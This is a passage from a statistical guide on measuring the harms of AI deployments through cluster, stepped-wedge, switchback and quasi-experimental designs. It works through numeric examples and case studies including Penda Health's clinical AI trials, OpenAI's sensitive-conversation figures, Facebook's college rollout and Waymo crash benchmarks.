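At the 50% stage, programmers with the new version introduce 40 − 10 − 4 = 26 flaws and the others introduce 40 − 4 = 36. The test shows a reduction of 10, but full release would cut the number from 40 to 22, a reduction of 18. The test misses nearly half the benefit because some of it reaches the comparison group. If the new version introduced flaws instead of preventing them, the test would understate the harm by just as much, which is more worrying.

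The bias runs the other way when harm moves from one group to the other, as when a filter drives attackers to unfiltered accounts.

The usual remedy is to randomise something larger than a user, or to randomise time. The table sets out four ways of doing this.

| Design | What chance decides | Main assumption | Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster randomisation | Which organisations, sites or regions get the system | People in different clusters don't affect each other | Compare averages across clusters |
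| Two-level design | What share of each cluster gets the system, then which users | Spillover stays inside the cluster and depends only on the share | Also compare untreated users across clusters with different shares |
| Stepped wedge | The order in which sites get the system, until all have it | Sites don't affect each other, and the model is right about how the effect changes with time | Compare sites within each period, and each site with its own past |
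| Switchback | Whether the whole system is on or off in each period | The effect fades soon after a switch | Compare "on" periods with "off" periods, leaving out the time just after a switch |

### Assigning whole clusters

In cluster randomisation, everyone in an organisation gets the same version, so spillover between colleagues becomes part of the measured effect. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a ride-hailing company testing an app feature for drivers. Drivers in the same city affect one another, so the company should randomise cities.

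A cluster has to be large enough to contain the spillover, but larger clusters mean fewer of them, and the analysis has to allow for that, for example through the design effect used to plan the sample size. If a developer splits six organisations into two groups of three, there are 20 possible assignments. The most extreme result, in either direction, would occur by chance in 2 of the 20, so the p-value can't fall below 10%, however much traffic there is. With 12 organisations split evenly, there are 924 possible assignments, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.2%.

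Randomising by cluster can also help when the victims aren't users. A developer could turn on a new anti-scam safeguard in randomly chosen countries and count the scams that people in each country report to police and banks. This design would measure the safeguard's effect poorly when scammers target people abroad.

### Randomising clinicians at Penda Health

Penda Health's tests of AI Consult are the best-documented AI deployments of this type. The first study randomised clinicians, so each clinician was a cluster of visits. The median was 395 visits for clinicians who had the tool and 428 for those who didn't. Randomising whole clinics would have contained more of the spillover, but the study covered only 15 clinics, and Penda's clinicians work at more than one of them.

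The study shows several ways interference can arise. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Typical notes by clinicians without the tool grew from about 400 to 490 characters over the study, though a general push for better records could also explain this. Clinicians from both groups attended the same visit in 1,166 cases, mainly because of shift changes, and the analysis excluded these visits.

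The tool also used up shared resources. Clinicians with it spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it. If waiting patients went to whoever was free, the comparison group would have been busier, which could make the tool look better than it was. The model's responses slowed as simultaneous calls increased, which helps explain the late warnings in the first month. Penda's silent calls for the comparison group would have added to the load.

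Clinicians without the tool probably didn't pick up much skill from their colleagues. The share of their visits whose first warning was red stayed between 45% and 50% throughout, while it fell among clinicians who had the tool.

The size of the benefit depended heavily on the coaching that began in March. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in the main period and 4.3% in the induction month, with a 95% confidence interval for the induction month from 3.0% more errors to 11.1% fewer. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning was similar in both groups at first, but later fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. An analysis that accounted for similarity between visits handled by the same clinician gave almost the same reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors. The reduction in test-ordering errors was also similar, at about 10%, but was no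 longer statistically significant.

A larger concern is that the physicians who rated the visits saw only the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write more will produce better records even if patients get the same care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, and ratings of these may depend most on what the clinician wrote down. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between pairs of raters scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

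Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about visits with the tool and five about visits without it. Each group had one death. These numbers are far too small to compare the groups. The reviewers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm. The patient who died in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain. AI Consult, running silently, had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. A developer that runs a safeguard silently in its comparison group should decide beforehand whether someone will read the most serious warnings in time to act on them.

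*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, gives the full results of the later trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. The trial randomised 103 clinicians in 16 clinics. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

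The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). But in the main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The two results probably differ because the randomisation left the clinics badly unbalanced. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of the clinician, the raw comparison mixes that difference with the effect of the tool. The adjustment is sensible, but with fewer than 200 failures and such uneven clinics, the result depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. Penda randomised clinicians separately within each clinic in its first study, and doing so again would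 have reduced the problem.

The trial was also too small. It was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, with a design effect of 1.5. With the same design effect and the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a 23% reduction would take about 41,000 patients, roughly four times as many as enrolled. For deaths and hospitalisations (14 with the tool and 17 without), simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

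Several things could have made the groups more alike than they should have been. Clinicians in the same clinic could swap ideas, and a software fault briefly gave AI Consult to some of the comparison group, affecting 45 visits. The trial also began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. If clinicians were randomised without regard to their group in the first study, perhaps half the comparison clinicians who had taken part in it had just spent up to 11 weeks with the tool, and they would have kept whatever they had learned.

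Agweyu and colleagues also added no incentives to use the tool. Their expert panel rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as fully or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. So the first study is better evidence about the tool with active coaching, and the trial about its routine use. The trial also makes a large effect on treatment failure unlikely.

### Measuring the spillover itself

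A cluster trial's result includes spillover, but the trial can't show how much of the effect comes from it. This matters during a staged release because a developer that has released a system to 10% of users wants to know whether the effect will change once everyone has it.

A two-level design makes two draws. The first gives each organisation a share, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and the second picks that share of its users. In the coding example, the results would be:

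| Share with the new version | Flaws per 1,000 programmers with it | Flaws per 1,000 programmers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 40 |
| 50% | 26 | 36 |
| 100% | 22 | – |

The direct effect is 26 − 36 = −10. The spillover on untreated programmers is 36 − 40 = −4 when half their colleagues have the new version, and the total effect is 22 − 40 = −18. An analyst can fit all the groups at once with

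Y = μ + δz + γs + error

where μ is the rate with nobody treated, δ the direct effect and γ the spillover when the share goes from 0 to 1. In this example δ is −10 and γ is −8.

Comparing colleagues measures the direct effect, so a few organisations can be enough to estimate it well. Measuring the spillover requires comparing organisations, which takes many more of them. If the flaw rate typically varies by 6 per 1,000 between organisations, detecting a spillover of 4 per 1,000 with 80% power would require about 36 organisations at 0% and 36 at 50%.

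The straight line is also an assumption. Programmers might keep checking the assistant's code while only a few of their colleagues use it, then stop once everybody does. A developer that has tried giving the system to only 10% and 20% of users has no evidence about whether this happens, so it should give the system to everyone in at least a few organisations early on.

### Rolling out to every site in random order

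Organisations may refuse to join a study if they might never get the system. In a stepped-wedge design, every site starts without it and gets it by the end, in random order. A developer that chooses the order itself needs the methods for unrandomised comparisons in the next section.

Suppose 12 organisations get a new AI system in four waves of three over five periods. They all have the same traffic and 100 incidents per 100,000 conversations in period 1. Incidents then fall by 10% per period at every organisation, perhaps because staff are getting better at spotting bad answers. The system has no effect on incidents.

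| Period | Organisations with the system | Incidents per 100,000 with the system | Incidents per 100,000 without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 6 | 81 | 81 |
| 4 | 9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 65.6 | – |

Pooling all the data is misleading because most of the periods with the system come late, when incidents are lower anyway. Incidents average 73.3 across the 30 organisation-periods with the system and 90.5 across the 30 without it, an apparent reduction of 19%. Adding the stages of a company's rollout together misleads for the same reason.

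Comparing organisations within the same period removes the error. The difference is zero in periods 2, 3 and 4, and no comparison is possible in the other two.

In practice the organisations would also differ from each other, and three of them make a small group. The model that the statisticians Hussey and Hughes published in 2007 therefore also compares each organisation with its own past:

Y_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + θX_ij + e_ij

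Here Y_ij is the incident rate of organisation i in period j, and μ is the overall level. α_i is the difference between organisation i's usual rate and that level, with variance τ² across organisations. β_j is the change that all organisations share in period j, X_ij is 1 if organisation i has the system in period j and 0 otherwise, and e_ij is noise with variance σ². θ is the treatment effect. In the example, the β terms account for the falling trend, and the estimate of θ is zero.

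The precision depends on the rollout schedule. With I organisations and T periods, the variance of the estimated effect is

Var(θ) = Iσ²(σ² + Tτ²) ÷ [(IU − W)σ² + (U² + ITU − TW − IV)τ²]

U, the number of organisation-periods with the system, is 30. W is the sum over periods of the squared number of treated organisations, 0² + 3² + 6² + 9² + 12² = 270. V is the sum over organisations of the squared number of treated periods, 3 × (4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 90. The formula then reduces to 12σ²(σ² + 5τ²) ÷ (90σ² + 270τ²).

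If each organisation has 100,000 conversations per period, chance alone moves its rate by about 9 per 100,000. If usual rates also vary by about 20 between organisations, the standard error of θ is 4.2, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 12 per 100,000, or 14% of the average rate. A simpler trial that gave the system to six organisations for all five periods and compared them with the other six, without using earlier records, would have a standard error of 11.8. The change would have to be about 33 per 100,000 for that trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

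The simpler trial is better if the organisations are very similar. The stepped wedge is better once τ² is more than a third of σ², and most real organisations probably differ by more than that.

### Harm that builds up

The Hussey and Hughes model assumes that the system's full effect appears immediately and then stays constant. This is a bad assumption for harms such as dependence or lost skill.

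Suppose instead that the system causes 5 extra incidents per 100,000 in an organisation's first period of use, 10 in its second, 15 in its third and 20 in its fourth. The average over the 30 exposed organisation-periods is 10 extra incidents. But if the analyst fits the model with a separate fixed baseline for each organisation, this schedule gives the estimate

1.0 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.5

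The weights on the later periods of use are negative because the model treats early organisations as a comparison group for late ones. By period 5 every organisation has the system, so the model counts the harm that has built up in the first wave as a background rise in incidents and subtracts it. If the system caused no extra incidents in the first two periods of use, 10 in the third and 20 in the fourth, the estimate would be −5, wrongly implying that the system had reduced incidents.

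This can be fixed by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure, as Xiong and colleagues do. In simplified form, their model is

Y_it = α_i + β_t + τ_0 z_it + τ_1 z_i,t−1 + … + τ_ℓ z_i,t−ℓ + e_it

where z_it shows whether site i has the system in period t, τ_0 is the immediate effect, and τ_1 to τ_ℓ are the further effects that appear one to ℓ periods later. Adding them up gives the effect after long use. The analyst has to choose ℓ in advance. If it is too short the estimate can be biased, and if it is too long the estimate is less precise than it could be.

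### When to start each wave

Xiong and colleagues ask which starting times would give the most precise estimates of these effects, where precision is one divided by the variance. They maximise the trace of the precision matrix, which is roughly the total precision across all the effects. They also wanted to minimise the variance of the long-run effect estimate, but that problem has no general analytical solution. They assume that sites don't affect each other and that every site keeps the system once it has it.

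If the whole effect is immediate, the best share of sites with the system in period t of T is (2t − 1)/(2T), which rises in a straight line. For five periods, the shares are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With 12 organisations, the nearest whole numbers are 1, 4, 6, 8 and 11, instead of the 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 in the example. By their formula, this improves precision by only about 6% over four waves of three, and one organisation would have to wait until after the study to get the system.

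When effects take time to appear, the best schedule is S-shaped: few sites start early or late, and most start in the middle. For seven periods and effects that take up to two further periods to appear, the share of sites that have started by each period is 0%, 11%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 89% and 100%. The slow start keeps more sites in the comparison group for longer, and would also suit a developer that is worried about harm. The slow finish leaves time to see the delayed effects in most sites.

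To test this, Xiong and colleagues simulated 2,000 experiments using records of flu visits in US metropolitan areas. The S-shaped schedule with 25 areas had a smaller error than a schedule with 50 areas, half of which started at the midpoint. The paper's claim to reduce the cost of experiments by over 50% is based on this comparison, but few people planning a stepped wedge would choose the midpoint schedule. The straight-line schedule needed only about 10% more areas than the S-shaped one, and it did slightly better when there were no delayed effects.

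Balancing the waves helped more than the choice between those two schedules. Grouping areas with similar past records, then spreading each group evenly across the waves, reduced the number of areas needed by a further 20%. The same pattern appeared in data on home medical visits, grocery shopping and loans. So a developer with equal-sized waves would probably gain little from changing their sizes, and would benefit more from spreading the high-incident organisations across them.

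The paper also includes an adaptive version, which adjusts the pace of the rollout as data arrive and stops once the estimate is precise enough. In simulations with at least 14 possible periods, it reduced estimation error by more than 20% compared with a fixed schedule stopped at the same point. The stopping rule depends on how noisy the data are, not on whether the system seems to be working, which avoids one common source of false positives. But the proof assumes that the noise is symmetric around zero. Counts of rare incidents aren't symmetric, since most sites will have none and a few will have several, so a developer would need to check by simulation that the method still works.

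### Switching the whole system on and off

Some resources are shared by every user, so there are no separate clusters to randomise. Suppose a chatbot company has one team of human reviewers who handle conversations that may involve a crisis. A more sensitive detector would send them more conversations. People wait 20 minutes for a reviewer with the old detector, and would wait 35 if every user had the new one. If the company gives the new detector to half its users, everyone joins the same queue and waits about 27 minutes. The user-level test shows no difference in waiting time, even though full release would add 15 minutes.

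In a switchback design, the company puts all users on one version for a day at a time. To balance the days of the week, it can pair each day with the same weekday a week later and toss a coin to decide which of the two gets the new detector. Four weeks give 14 pairs and 16,384 possible schedules. The analyst compares average waits on the two sets of days, then calculates the same difference for the other schedules to see how often chance would produce a difference at least as large.

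The main threat is carryover from one period to the next. If yesterday's backlog still determines the wait for the first six hours of each day, those hours reflect yesterday's detector. They make up a quarter of the day, so the measured difference shrinks from 15 minutes to about 11. Leaving out the first six hours of every day recovers the 15-minute difference but discards a quarter of the data. Longer periods lose a smaller share of the data but leave fewer periods to randomise.

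Switchbacks therefore suit effects that disappear quickly, such as queues, response times and server failures. They measure lasting harm poorly. Xiong and colleagues note that drivers who try a new app feature may keep their new habits after the feature is removed. Similarly, somebody who comes to depend on a companion chatbot during its "on" days will still depend on it during the "off" days, so the comparison will miss much of the harm.

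## Finding a comparison group when nobody was randomised

Analysts often cannot randomise a release. A company may have launched first in the countries where it had staff, or switched everyone over on the same day. The analyst then has to find a comparison group some other way and argue that it resembles the treated group. The table lists five possible sources of comparison groups, roughly from most to least convincing.

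| Comparison | Assumption | Check | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites still waiting for the system | Harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups | Compare the groups' trends before release | The developer picked early sites because harm there was unusually high |
| People just below a score threshold that decides access | Nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold | Count the people on each side and compare their earlier records | People or reviewers push scores over the line |
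| A weighted mix of other sites (synthetic control) | A mix that matched the site before release would have gone on matching it | Repeat the analysis on sites that got nothing | Something else happens at the one treated site |
| The previous version's record | Nothing else that affects harm changed | See how much the rate moved when there was no release | Users, safeguards and graders change along with the model |
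| An outside benchmark | Outsiders face the same conditions and record harm the same way | Try several benchmarks, and an outcome the system can't affect | The two sides define harm or exposure differently |

A strictly enforced threshold can be more convincing than waiting sites, but it gives an answer only for people near the threshold.

### Before and after

Comparing the new version with the old version's record is the easiest option, because every company has logs, but it can easily mistake an existing trend for an effect of the release. Suppose harm falls by 2 per 100,000 conversations every week because staff keep improving a filter, going from 48 to 34 over the eight weeks before a release and from 32 to 26 over the four weeks after it. The average drops from 41 to 29, so the company concludes that the new version cut harm by 29%, when it had no effect. Extending the earlier trend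 past the release date, which statisticians call an interrupted time series, gives the right answer here, but only because the trend happened to continue.

Rates of misbehaviour vary a lot even without a new model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were each in use, and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median variation between one model and the next. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between models was larger, so the largest changes did tend to come with new models. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, hateful answers rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, while unsafe answers about self-harm went from 5.6 to 5.5. A before-and-after comparison might detect a change as large as the rise in hateful answers, but it is a poor way to look for small effects.

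Part of the variation within a deployment may come from deliberate changes, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was live. Some of it is probably chance. The sample had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week, so a harm with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4, because the data covered too little of its deployment.

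A developer can compare the change in harm after a release with the changes that happen without one. If the rate of harm moved by more than 20% in ten of the last 30 months that had no release, a 20% change after a release is weak evidence that the release caused it. The developer can also replay the same stored conversations through both versions, so that changes in what users ask don't affect the comparison.

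### OpenAI's claim of 65 to 80 percent

The fall in undesired responses that OpenAI announced in October 2025 rests on a before-and-after comparison. The company wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides to what good and bad responses look like in sensitive conversations. It then estimated how often responses in live traffic failed to comply fully with them, and compared the new model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. OpenAI also reported automated tests and ratings by clinicians:

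| Topic | Fall in undesired responses in live traffic, against August GPT-5 | Compliant responses in automated tests, previous GPT-5 → new model | Fall in undesired responses according to clinicians, against GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

Besides changing the model, OpenAI added break reminders, expanded access to crisis hotlines and sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. These changes may have altered the mix of conversations behind the live estimates. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% to the improved model and additional safeguards together. It warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the figures for such rare events, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users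 change.

To explain the whole drop, changes in traffic, grading and other safeguards would have had to cut the rate by 65% on their own. That is possible if the grading changed, but otherwise it seems unlikely. If they had only halved the rate, the model would still have cut it from 50% of the original to 35%, a further 30% reduction.

The automated tests are a fairer comparison, because both models answered the same prompts. Non-compliant responses fell by 89%, 61% and 94% on the three topics. But OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to elicit bad responses, and if it chose them because earlier models had failed on them, the tests would lack prompts that only the new model fails on. OpenAI also used the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may do worse on problems the taxonomies leave out.

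The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their ratings are a useful second opinion but can't confirm the 65–80% figure. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71–77% of responses, which is modest for a choice between "desirable" and "undesirable". Random disagreement like this usually makes an improvement look smaller than it is.

Taken together, this is good evidence that ChatGPT's responses improved a lot by OpenAI's own definition, but not that fewer users came to harm.

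### Regions still waiting

Regions that haven't yet received the new version can show what would have happened without it. For example, a company could launch in one region while another waits, and count incidents per 100,000 conversations in both.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early region | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Waiting region | 30 | 45 | +15 |

A before-and-after comparison of the early region suggests that the new version added 10 incidents. But incidents rose by 15 in the region where the company changed nothing. If they would have risen by 15 in the early region too, it would have reached 55 without the new version. It reached 50, so the estimated effect is

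(50 − 40) − (45 − 30) = −5

This method is called difference-in-differences. It lets the regions have different levels of harm, as long as the rate would have changed by the same amount in both. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | early] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | waiting]

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the left-hand side includes the outcome the early region would have had without the new version. Researchers usually check whether outcomes in the two regions moved together in the months before the launch. Similar movement is reassuring when the data are precise, but when incidents are rare the check can easily miss a real difference in trends.

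The assumption also depends on the scale. Incidents in the waiting region rose by 15 per 100,000, or 50%. If the early region's rate would also have risen by 50% without the deployment, it would have reached 60, and the estimated effect is −10 instead of −5. The choice of scale can change the sign. If the waiting region's rate had gone from 20 to 28, the estimate would be +2 assuming the same absolute increase in the early region and −6 assuming the same percentage increase. The analyst should choose the scale in advance, preferably by looking at how the regions' rates moved together in the past.

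Difference-in-differences often fails because of how the company chose which region to deploy to first. Suppose two regions normally have 40 incidents per 100,000, but one has a bad month with 60, so the company gives it a new safeguard first. The next month both regions are at 40, and the estimate is (40 − 60) − (40 − 40) = −20, even if the safeguard does nothing. Using a longer baseline that leaves out the bad month avoids most of this error.

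The estimate is also noisy, because it combines the errors of four rates. With a million conversations per region in each period, its standard error is about 4 per 100,000, so the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of −5 runs from about −13 to +3. More conversations would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't correct for a local news story that raised incidents in one region. More regions would be needed to measure how much incident rates diverge between regions without the deployment.

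### When regions start at different times

Most rollouts have several regions and several launch dates. Analysts usually fit the same kind of regression as the Hussey and Hughes model for stepped wedges, and it fails in the same way when harm builds up. If the order of waves isn't random, they also have to assume parallel trends.

A small example shows where the error comes from. Without the system, three regions would each have 40 incidents per 100,000 in every period. The system adds 5 in a region's first period of use and 15 in its second.

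| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region A, starts in period 2 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Region B, starts in period 3 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Region C, still waiting | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose the company has data only for A and B. From period 1 to period 2, A rises by 5 while B, still waiting for the system, stays flat, which gives a correct estimate of +5. From period 2 to period 3, B rises by 5 when it gets the system, but A rises by 10 because its harm is still building up. Using A as the comparison group therefore gives 5 − 10 = −5. The regression averages the two estimates and gives an effect of zero, although the system caused harm in every period of use. If the analyst adds region C, the regression gives 5, still below the true average of 8.3.

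Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, solve this by never using a region that already has the system as a comparison. For each group of regions that started in period g, and for each later period t, they calculate a separate effect:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | started in g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | not yet treated]

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". The calculation measures each group's change since the period just before it started, and subtracts the change over the same time in regions still waiting. In the example this gives 5 for A in period 2, 15 for A in period 3 and 5 for B in period 3, all correct. Averaging these results by length of use shows the harm growing from 5 to 15, and averaging all three gives 8.3.

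The method can't estimate effects for a period when no region is waiting. Without region C, it could estimate only the first of the three effects. A developer that expects slow harms therefore needs to keep some regions waiting for as long as those harms take to develop. Analysts can also limit the parallel trends assumption to regions with similar characteristics, such as size or past harm, and this narrower assumption is often easier to believe.

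### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

The best-known study to use a staggered rollout to measure psychological harm is about Facebook. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in batches over the following two years, when most people needed an email address from an admitted college to join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) linked the date when Facebook reached each college to more than 430,000 responses to the National College Health Assessment, a survey that asks students about their mental health. It compared the change in students' answers at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges that hadn't.

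Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. This is an estimated 22% or so of the effect of losing a job. The share of students reporting severe depression rose by about 7%, and the share reporting an anxiety disorder by about 20%. The effects were larger for students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

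Facebook reached more selective colleges earlier, so a simple comparison of colleges with and without it would have mixed its effect with differences between their students. The researchers instead compared each college with its own past, and they found no sign that colleges reached early and colleges reached late had been diverging before Facebook arrived. Estimates from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and several similar ones were close to the original result.

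Each college got access to Facebook all at once, so the estimate includes spillover between students, as in a cluster trial. The study used a survey that an outside organisation was already running at colleges with and without Facebook, so the company had no influence over how students' distress was recorded.

The main weakness is that something else could have changed at each college at about the same time as Facebook arrived. This is less plausible than a single coincidence, because it would have to happen repeatedly, in the same order as Facebook's expansion. The survey also didn't record who used Facebook or for how long. The result applies to the Facebook of 2004 to 2006, which was mostly a directory of profiles, so it is weak evidence about today's social media and even weaker evidence about chatbots.

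### When only one site has the system

When the system launches in a single country and no other country is a good match, synthetic control builds a match from several countries. The analyst chooses weights for the countries still waiting for the system, none negative and adding up to one, so that their weighted average outcome follows the treated country's as closely as possible before the launch.

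| Incidents per 100,000 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated country | 40 | 44 | 42 | 52 |
| Waiting country X | 30 | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Waiting country Y | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| Half X and half Y | 40 | 44 | 42 | 45 |

The average of X and Y matches the treated country exactly in the first three months, although neither resembles it on its own. After the launch, the average is 45 incidents and the treated country has 52, so the estimated effect is +7 incidents.

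To judge whether a gap of 7 is large, the analyst repeats the calculation for each waiting country as if the launch had happened there. If there are 19 waiting countries and none shows a gap as large, the real gap is the largest of 20, which gives a p-value of 5%. With fewer than 19 waiting countries, the p-value can't be as low as 5%, the usual threshold for significance.

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) used this method in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* to study California's 1988 tobacco control programme. Cigarette sales in a weighted average of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut closely matched California's before the programme. By 2000, annual sales per person were about 26 packs lower in California than in the weighted average. This gap was larger for California than for any of the 38 comparison states, relative to how closely sales had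 matched before the programme.

The sales data covered nearly two decades before the programme, and a new AI product rarely has that much history. In the invented example, three months of data are far too few, because many mixes could fit them by luck. Rare incidents make this worse, since the weights will fit noise. The method also can't separate the deployment's effect from that of an unrelated event in the treated country, such as a new law that makes people report more incidents.

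### A score that decides who gets the safeguard

Companies often apply a safeguard only to users whose risk score passes some threshold. Users just above and just below the threshold should be nearly identical apart from the safeguard, so comparing them can measure its effect. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

Suppose a company scores users from 0 to 100 and gives extra protection to everyone who scores 70 or more. Without protection, a user's chance of a harmful conversation next month is 0.02% times their score, so it is 1.4% at a score of 70. Protection cuts this risk by a quarter. If protected users have an average score of 80 and the others 30, then 1.2% of protected users have a harmful conversation, against 0.6% of the rest. Comparing these rates makes protection appear to double the risk. At the threshold, the rate drops from 1.4% to 1.05%, which gives the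 correct effect there of −0.35 percentage points.

Few people score exactly 70, so the analyst has to use a band around it. Comparing averages for users within five points on either side gives a biased estimate of −0.26, because users above the threshold are riskier to begin with. Fitting a separate line on each side and comparing the two lines at the threshold corrects this bias, but it takes about four times as many users, roughly 63,000 on each side, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

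The design fails if people can control which side of the threshold a score falls on. Users might learn what raises their score and stay just below the line, or reviewers deciding who gets a restricted model might raise a favoured applicant's score from 69 to 70. Warning signs include too many people just on one side of the threshold and a sudden jump at the threshold in people's earlier records. The company should use the score from the day it made the decision, because the safeguard may change later scores.

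### Matching the first users to similar ones

A developer that began with staff or volunteers may have no waiting region or threshold, but it can still look for other users who resemble those first users. Liu, Mattos and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian causal inference in automotive software engineering and online evaluation*, studied software that predicts a car's route to save energy. The software affected engine control, so the carmaker didn't want to give it to a large random group. It put the software in 38 cars that its employees leased and used 1,100 customers' cars in Sweden as the comparison.

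The researchers estimated each car's propensity score, the probability that a car with its characteristics would be in the treated group, and then matched treated cars to untreated ones with similar scores. This makes the groups alike on the characteristics used to estimate the score, but not necessarily on others, and Liu and colleagues point out that the data can't show whether an important one is missing. Employees of a carmaker may drive differently from customers in ways that no log records. Similarly, staff testing a chatbot may know its weak points and avoid them.

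With 38 treated cars, a company can measure the effect on energy use, which is recorded on every trip, but not on crashes. Liu and colleagues recommend randomising where possible. Otherwise, they suggest matching if the company knows and records all the important differences between the groups, a threshold design if one continuous variable dominates, and difference-in-differences if important differences may be unobserved.

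### Robotaxis against human drivers

Self-driving taxis are the best-documented example of a system judged against an outside benchmark, in this case how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Waymo publishes its mileage and has driven far more miles without a human driver than its American rivals.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) is an independent comparison of Waymo's crashes with human drivers' crashes by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They took the Waymo data from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, and the data on human drivers from state police records. They excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't then operate.

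| 2021–2024 | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

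Waymo's crash rate is still 67% lower than the human benchmark after adjusting for where it drove, so the overall figure is not another case of Simpson's paradox. The adjustment is needed because Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco than humans did. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles gives the benchmark of 3.84 crashes per million miles.

The definition of a crash matters much more. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cites the institute's estimate that about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, including a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, they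 classed 25 as "yes" and 39 as "maybe", and counted both. Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate. Counting all 372 would make it 83% higher, but that would compare every incident, however minor, with only the human crashes that reached the police.

The judgements aren't arbitrary, since police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers thought reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. But the companies write the reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify such reports and found that its classifications reflected the operators' framing. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Human readers may be less influenced by the framing, but they rely on the same text.

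A better way to limit the problem is to count outcomes that are hard to leave out. Over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than the benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3, where the benchmark predicts 58). Waymo doesn't correct either benchmark for unreported human crashes, which if anything makes the reductions look smaller. But it counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so a missing report could lower its total.

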